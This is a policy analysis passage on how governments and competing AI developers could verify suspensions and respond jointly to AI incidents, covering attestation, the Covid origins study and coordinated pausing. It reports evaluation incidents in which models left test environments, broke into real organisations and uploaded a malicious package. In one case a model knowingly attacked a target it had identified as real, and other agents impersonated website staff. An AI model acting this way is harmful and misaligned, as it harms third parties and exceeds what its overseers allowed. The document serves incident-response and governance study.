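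In attestation, a chip signs a statement of which software it loaded at startup, and an inspector can check the signature remotely. Twenty thousand valid statements would show that every declared chip had started with approved software. The agreement would also have to ensure that this software could load only approved models. Nvidia has sold chips with attestation for several years. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described it as limited to work on a single chip, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also protects the links between several chips. However, inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer to rely on the signatures, and Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors.

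By noon the next day, the inspectors could be fairly confident that this data centre was not training the model or serving it to many customers. But they would know nothing about servers the government had not declared, or about copies of the model the company made before the suspension. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress.

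A government promise to switch off and seal the 2,000 chips would be easier to verify. Inspectors could confirm it on the first afternoon with seals and a meter on those racks, without learning anything about the other 18,000. The company would lose the use of the sealed chips, and the model might still run elsewhere, but both sides could agree on whether the government had kept its promise.

### The joint study of Covid-19's origins

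Examining evidence together can also fail to settle a dispute. In May 2020 governments asked the WHO to help identify the animal source of the new coronavirus. The terms of reference for the Chinese part of the study, dated 31 July (WHO, 2020), left the first stage of research largely to Chinese scientists and gave China a say in choosing the foreign experts. According to WHO, the joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members and worked from 14 January to 10 February 2021. The international members spent the first two weeks in quarantine.

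Chinese institutions held the data, and their researchers had searched about 76,000 patient records in Wuhan for infections that predated December 2019 and concluded there were none. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said the visitors asked for anonymised records of 174 early patients but received only summaries. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese half, said that everyone had looked at the data together in Wuhan but that Chinese law barred the visitors from taking some of it away.

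Both halves also had to agree on the text. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international half, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had at first opposed any mention of a laboratory accident. He said they agreed to mention it two days before the mission ended, on condition that the team did not recommend specific studies of it. The published text called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" and transmission through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely".

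CIDRAP's *Report on COVID origins highlights clues to animal-human jump* describes immediate calls for more openness from China after the WHO-convened study. Tedros joined those calls and said in a WHO statement that all hypotheses remained open. Fourteen governments, including the United States, complained that the experts had lacked complete original data. Xinhua's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), which gives the Chinese account, describes the cooperation as open and transparent. When the WHO proposed a second stage in July 2021, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan, China refused.

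The WHO then turned to a standing panel of independent scientists with a mandate to evaluate all the available findings independently (WHO 2021), so China no longer had to approve the conclusions. According to the WHO, the panel published its report in June 2025. The panel thought the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not settle the question because China had not provided hundreds of early genetic sequences or the information the panel wanted about the laboratories. The panel was also divided. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others had their names removed from the text.

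The joint team finished its work and published an agreed text without deadlock, but the consent rule gave the Chinese half influence over what the team said about the most sensitive question. Changing the rule removed that influence but produced no new data. Some evidence may never have existed, because nobody was looking for the virus when the first people caught it.

Hashed logs would solve part of this problem for AI. The visitors to Wuhan could not check whether a summary left something out, whereas an investigator with a hash from the day of the incident could tell whether a log that arrived three months later was complete. The hospital's country would also hold half the evidence itself. But a government could still refuse to hand over the logs, and the investigators would then know only that the logs existed.

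### Joint, neutral or parallel teams

A joint team gives both sides access to the people who know the systems, and a shared conclusion is hard for either side to disown. But the team needs consent to begin, to enter a site, to see each set of records and to publish. Its members could make publication easier by agreeing at the start that each side may publish its own conclusions if they differ. Under that rule, the Wuhan team might have produced two accounts of the laboratory question, which would have been less diplomatic but more informative than a single account.

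A neutral team can write what it likes if the members have appointed it beforehand and given up the right to approve its text. Access is still a problem, because the country being inspected controls entry to its sites. This is true even under rules like those for chemical weapons, where an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it.

After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet government said the aircraft had been spying. The International Civil Aviation Organization investigated and concluded that the airliner had probably strayed by mistake, but it could not prove this without the flight recorders, which the Soviet navy had secretly recovered. Russia handed over the tapes in 1993, and they supported the explanation of a navigation error.

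Two national teams can each investigate what they can reach and then compare results, without needing a joint decision. This arrangement can protect secrets best, because neither side has to let the other into its buildings, but the results may conflict. After the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in 1898, Washington refused a joint investigation. A US naval inquiry blamed a mine, while a Spanish one blamed an explosion inside the ship. The two countries were at war within weeks of the American finding, though they had been quarrelling over Cuba for years.

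If a joint response requires an agreed finding, the developer's government can block the response by publishing a different finding. The members could agree beforehand to let the neutral engineer on call settle such disputes from the hashed logs. The engineer would then see only the disputed records.

For the United States and China, parallel teams are the easiest to start with. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the two countries' incident mechanism was not yet working in mid-November, and communication had depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. But the gap between technical skill and authority in both governments would hamper such teams, as would a shortage of American funding. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of CAISI, the US testing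 office, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

The two countries could practice checking each other's accounts before an incident occurs. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of verifying a treaty limit on their size. The treaty came into force two years later. In an AI version, each government would suspend a harmless model, secretly keep a few copies running, and see how many the other side's instruments detected.

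## Joint response among competing AI developers

When one company's agent escapes, its competitors may be running agents with the same weakness, so stopping the first agent may not be enough. In one respect, competing developers are better placed than rival states to respond together, because governments have authority over them. The US government can't order China to shut down a model, but its export control order in June led Anthropic to withdraw one.

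Developers are worse placed in another respect, because customers can switch from a company that pauses to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies sell models with the same fault. Over the next week, each model would do 12 units of damage, including 3 to its own developer. Pausing for the week costs a developer 4 units in delayed sales, plus 6 in lost business if its rival keeps running. If both pause, together they lose 8 and prevent 24 of damage. But neither will pause alone, since that would cost it 10 to avoid 3. Even a joint pause leaves each company 1 worse off, because it loses 4 to avoid 3, while outsiders would have suffered the other 9.

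A small fine or subsidy could therefore persuade both companies to sign an agreement to pause. Getting them to keep it is harder, because a company that secretly carries on while its rival pauses gets a payoff 7 higher than if it had paused too. The penalty for cheating would have to exceed 7 divided by the chance of detection.

Competition law is another obstacle. When competitors agree to restrict output, American courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. European law can exempt an agreement if consumers gain enough from it, but the companies have to judge this themselves and defend their judgement if challenged.

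Exchanging technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. The two American competition agencies said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law if companies designed the exchange properly. Governments can also permit closer coordination. During the pandemic in 2020, the US emergency agency FEMA used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision and gave them a defence against antitrust claims. A similar arrangement could let developers plan a joint pause before they needed one.

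### What the developers have agreed

The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded in July 2023, is the closest thing the industry has to a joint body. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, such as ways round their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, and the Forum's staff had spent the previous year working with members' lawyers on scope and legal protections. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged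 security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

The agreement has no known joint decision rule. The Frontier Model Forum's published descriptions of it mention no vote, veto or duty to pause, but the full text is not public, according to an online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. The Forum's workshop slides list a company's internal teams and the affected parties as the key actors in responding to an incident, with no mention of other developers.

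On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Each pledge binds only the company that made it. An embedded evaluator might learn of an incident the day it happens, but neither company is known to have given evaluators the power to order a pause or warn a competitor. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were among those who opposed new regulation.

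The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary, single-page text with four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

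The accord also does not create a joint decision rule. Its text, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord does not require anyone to tell a company's competitors when its auditor finds a fault they probably share.

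The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closer to filling that gap. A Nvidia-convened group of more than 120 organisations announced it on 4 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, members would report incidents and near misses confidentially and notify affected organisations promptly, and no single vendor could control the findings. That would stop any one company from vetoing the group's conclusions, but SAFE is still a draft and would not decide what members should do.

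### Four developers and one evaluator

The first real test of cooperation between developers came in July. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests for similar escapes. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The review eventually covered 141,006 test runs, of which six had led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

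All three incidents occurred in tests run by Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees. Irregular measures how dangerous its clients' models are by using them to attack simulated companies. The models were supposed to have no access to the internet, but Irregular's test machines were connected to it. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

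Irregular's other clients had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that Irregular had alerted it on 29 July that a model had attacked a real website with the same name as an invented target. Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Irregular had also alerted Google at the end of July, but The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think it needed to tell the public. Google confirmed the break-ins only around 18 September, after a newspaper report. Irregular then said that all four companies' cases were part of the same issue.

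Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces that issue to a single test scenario, the one with the unfortunate name. That scenario explains the OpenAI case, one of Google's and the most serious of Anthropic's. But Anthropic describes two more incidents in different scenarios. In one, its model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the other, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying the target as real. The open internet connection is therefore a better explanation of what these cases have in common than the scenario is.

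Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the episode is more about managing a supplier than about four laboratories losing control of their models. That is mostly right, though an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and attacked it anyway.

### What a shared body could have changed

By 24 July, Anthropic knew that models in Irregular's tests had reached the internet, and OpenAI heard five days later. A shared body with an officer on call could have passed on a one-line warning the same day, and every client could have stopped its tests. But the break-ins had already happened, Anthropic's earliest in April and Google's in May, so the warning would mainly have helped the victims repair the damage sooner.

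An earlier warning about near misses might have helped more. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about its agents on 27 June. If OpenAI had told competitors then and they had taken the alert seriously, Anthropic might have found its own cases almost four weeks sooner, since it needed only a day to find them once it started looking. But OpenAI did not yet understand what the alert meant, and a company is reluctant to report a problem to competitors before it knows whether it has one.

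Sharing is particularly useful for rare failures. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, a company that checks 2,000 runs has an 18% chance of seeing it. Four companies that each check 2,000 and pool the results have a 55% chance.

Very little of this required a joint decision. Anthropic could have sent the bare warning to competitors without anyone's consent, unless its contract with Irregular forbade it. Irregular could tell all its clients, without naming any of them, that its machines were online. It could also stop its own tests, and each developer could withdraw its models.

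Other steps, such as sharing transcripts of the attacks, needed consent. The transcripts would have been the most useful evidence for other developers, but they reveal how unreleased models behave and how to break into the victims' systems. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the victims. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on a framework for sharing them.

Each of Irregular's clients could also, in effect, veto disclosure of its own case. A week after Anthropic's announcement, a spokesperson for Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected anyone beyond the three developers then known (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later explained that it had timed its own account to follow its customers' announcements. It took the public seven weeks to learn the full list of affected clients.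 Developers could remove this veto by agreeing beforehand that a shared evaluator may name every affected client after, say, ten days.

The problem extends beyond Irregular. The UK's AI Security Institute found on 28 July that models had exceeded the limits of a separate test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI says that the institute told it about the incident on 3 August, and that an OpenAI model had reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that in October, agents tested by a third evaluator, Trajectory Labs, probed the research group's website and impersonated staff. The causes may have differed, but a common rule on internet access during tests would have been relevant to all of these cases.

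### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain research and development, and other developers should be told and pause related work. Researchers would then study the capability and put safeguards in place, and work would resume only when the models met agreed safety thresholds.

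Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Its core is the threshold for resuming, and someone has to decide whether a model has met it. The last column of the table is an inference about who would decide, based on who runs each version.

| Version | What triggers the pause | Who pauses | Who would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | A developer's model fails its tests | That developer, and others if public pressure moves them | Each developer for itself |
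| Agreement between developers | Any member's model fails | All members | The members, under their agreement |
| Common auditor | Any client's model fails the auditor's tests | All clients that have agreed to pause | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A model fails tests that the law requires | Every developer the law covers | The regulator |

The voluntary version raises few competition law problems, since each company acts on its own, but in the earlier example a company that pauses could lose 10 while its rival gains 6. The second version solves that problem if members keep their word, but it carries the greatest legal risk because competitors are agreeing to hold back products. Alaga and Schuett themselves identify antitrust law as a major obstacle.

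A common auditor reduces contact between competitors, but courts can still find an illegal agreement if each company signs with the auditor knowing that the others will do the same. Irregular's experience over the summer also shows a practical danger. When one evaluator tests nearly every company, its mistakes affect nearly all of them, and a faulty test could stop the whole industry. An arrangement required by law avoids most of the antitrust problem because companies are obeying the law, but it needs a legislature to act and applies only within that legislature's jurisdiction.

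A joint pause lets the leading developer keep its lead, so it has less reason to hide a failed test than if it had to stop alone. A company in second place loses a chance to catch up, so it has more reason to dispute that the danger applies to its own models.

The scheme would not have fitted the July incidents well. Their immediate cause was an open connection during a test, and no developer needed to stop training models to close it. A version for incidents could use a different trigger, such as a model leaving its test environment, and could at first pause only tests that use the same evaluator or settings. Companies are more likely to accept such a limited pause, and competition authorities have less reason to object because it takes no product off the market.

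### Nuclear operators and banks

American nuclear operators founded a joint body with real influence over its members, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams inspect each plant about every two years and give it a grade that its operator cannot veto. Chief executives see one another's grades at private meetings, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

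But INPO cannot shut a plant, and embarrassment does not always work. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees found that INPO's authority depended on the regulator behind it.

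The operators also had unusual reasons to police each other. American law makes all of them contribute if an accident at one plant exceeds its insurance, and a second serious accident might have shut down the whole industry. Most were regional monopolies at the time and did not compete for customers. AI developers compete with each other, and no comparable law makes Anthropic pay for an accident at OpenAI.

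Companies set up the financial sector's information-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999. Banks and other firms send it details of attacks, anonymously if they like, and label each item to limit who may see it. When attackers flooded American banks' websites in September 2012, the centre raised its alert level and circulated technical details that other banks could use. It cannot make a bank report anything or disconnect a system, but since 2022 banking regulators have required American banks to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours.

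The Frontier Model Forum resembles FS-ISAC much more than INPO. It could fairly easily extend its sharing categories to cover faulty test environments, because a warning places little burden on the other members. Members would find it harder to agree on grades and penalties. A law that made developers share the cost of one another's accidents would give them the same reason to agree that nuclear operators had, though it would also make careful companies pay for the accidents of careless ones.

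### Should a company have a veto?

Suppose the Forum's six members had to decide together whether an incident warranted a joint pause, and each read the evidence correctly 80% of the time, as in the earlier examples. They would act on 26% of real incidents if all six had to agree, but on 90% if four votes were enough. With four votes, they would also act on about 2% of false alarms. Unanimity would also let the developer at fault block every decision, so the case against a company veto looks strong.

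But the members' commercial interests would influence their votes too. In the earlier example, each company loses when everyone pauses but gains 6 when only its rival does. Competitors therefore have a reason to vote too readily to stop one company's model and too reluctantly to stop everyone's. Their votes also would not be independent, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

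Companies that vote on a competitor's product can use the vote to protect their own sales, as American producers of steel electrical conduit did in 1980. They feared that a safety association would approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, which rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel producers had no immunity from antitrust claims. If competing AI developers voted to suspend a company's model, that company could bring a similar case, and it might stop sharing its evidence with them long before that.

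It makes sense for a company to have a veto over disclosure of its own secrets and over permanent commitments it did not accept when it joined the body. A veto makes much less sense for a warning to others or a short pause in one kind of test, because delay puts outsiders at risk and a mistaken warning or pause does little harm.

For larger measures, such as suspending a model that millions of people use, a regulator would be a better tie-breaker than a vote of competitors. The companies could send it their evidence and disagreements, and it would have a fixed time to decide. The regulator does not gain when one company stops, and it can fine a company that ignores its decision. It could also order all of them to pause at once, so that none loses customers to the others or needs an agreement that might break competition law.

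The regulator would have to make the decision itself. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to North Carolina's dental board, which had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Practising dentists controlled the board, and the state had given it power without supervising its use. If an AI regulator simply approved whatever the largest developers proposed, those developers might also lack immunity, and smaller companies would have good reason to distrust the regulator.

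No American agency is ready for this job, since CAISI has the technical skill but no power over companies. A regulator might also favour a politically connected developer, or hesitate to stop a national champion while a foreign competitor kept running. A regulator could settle a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic, but the American and Chinese governments would still have to handle one between OpenAI and a developer in China.
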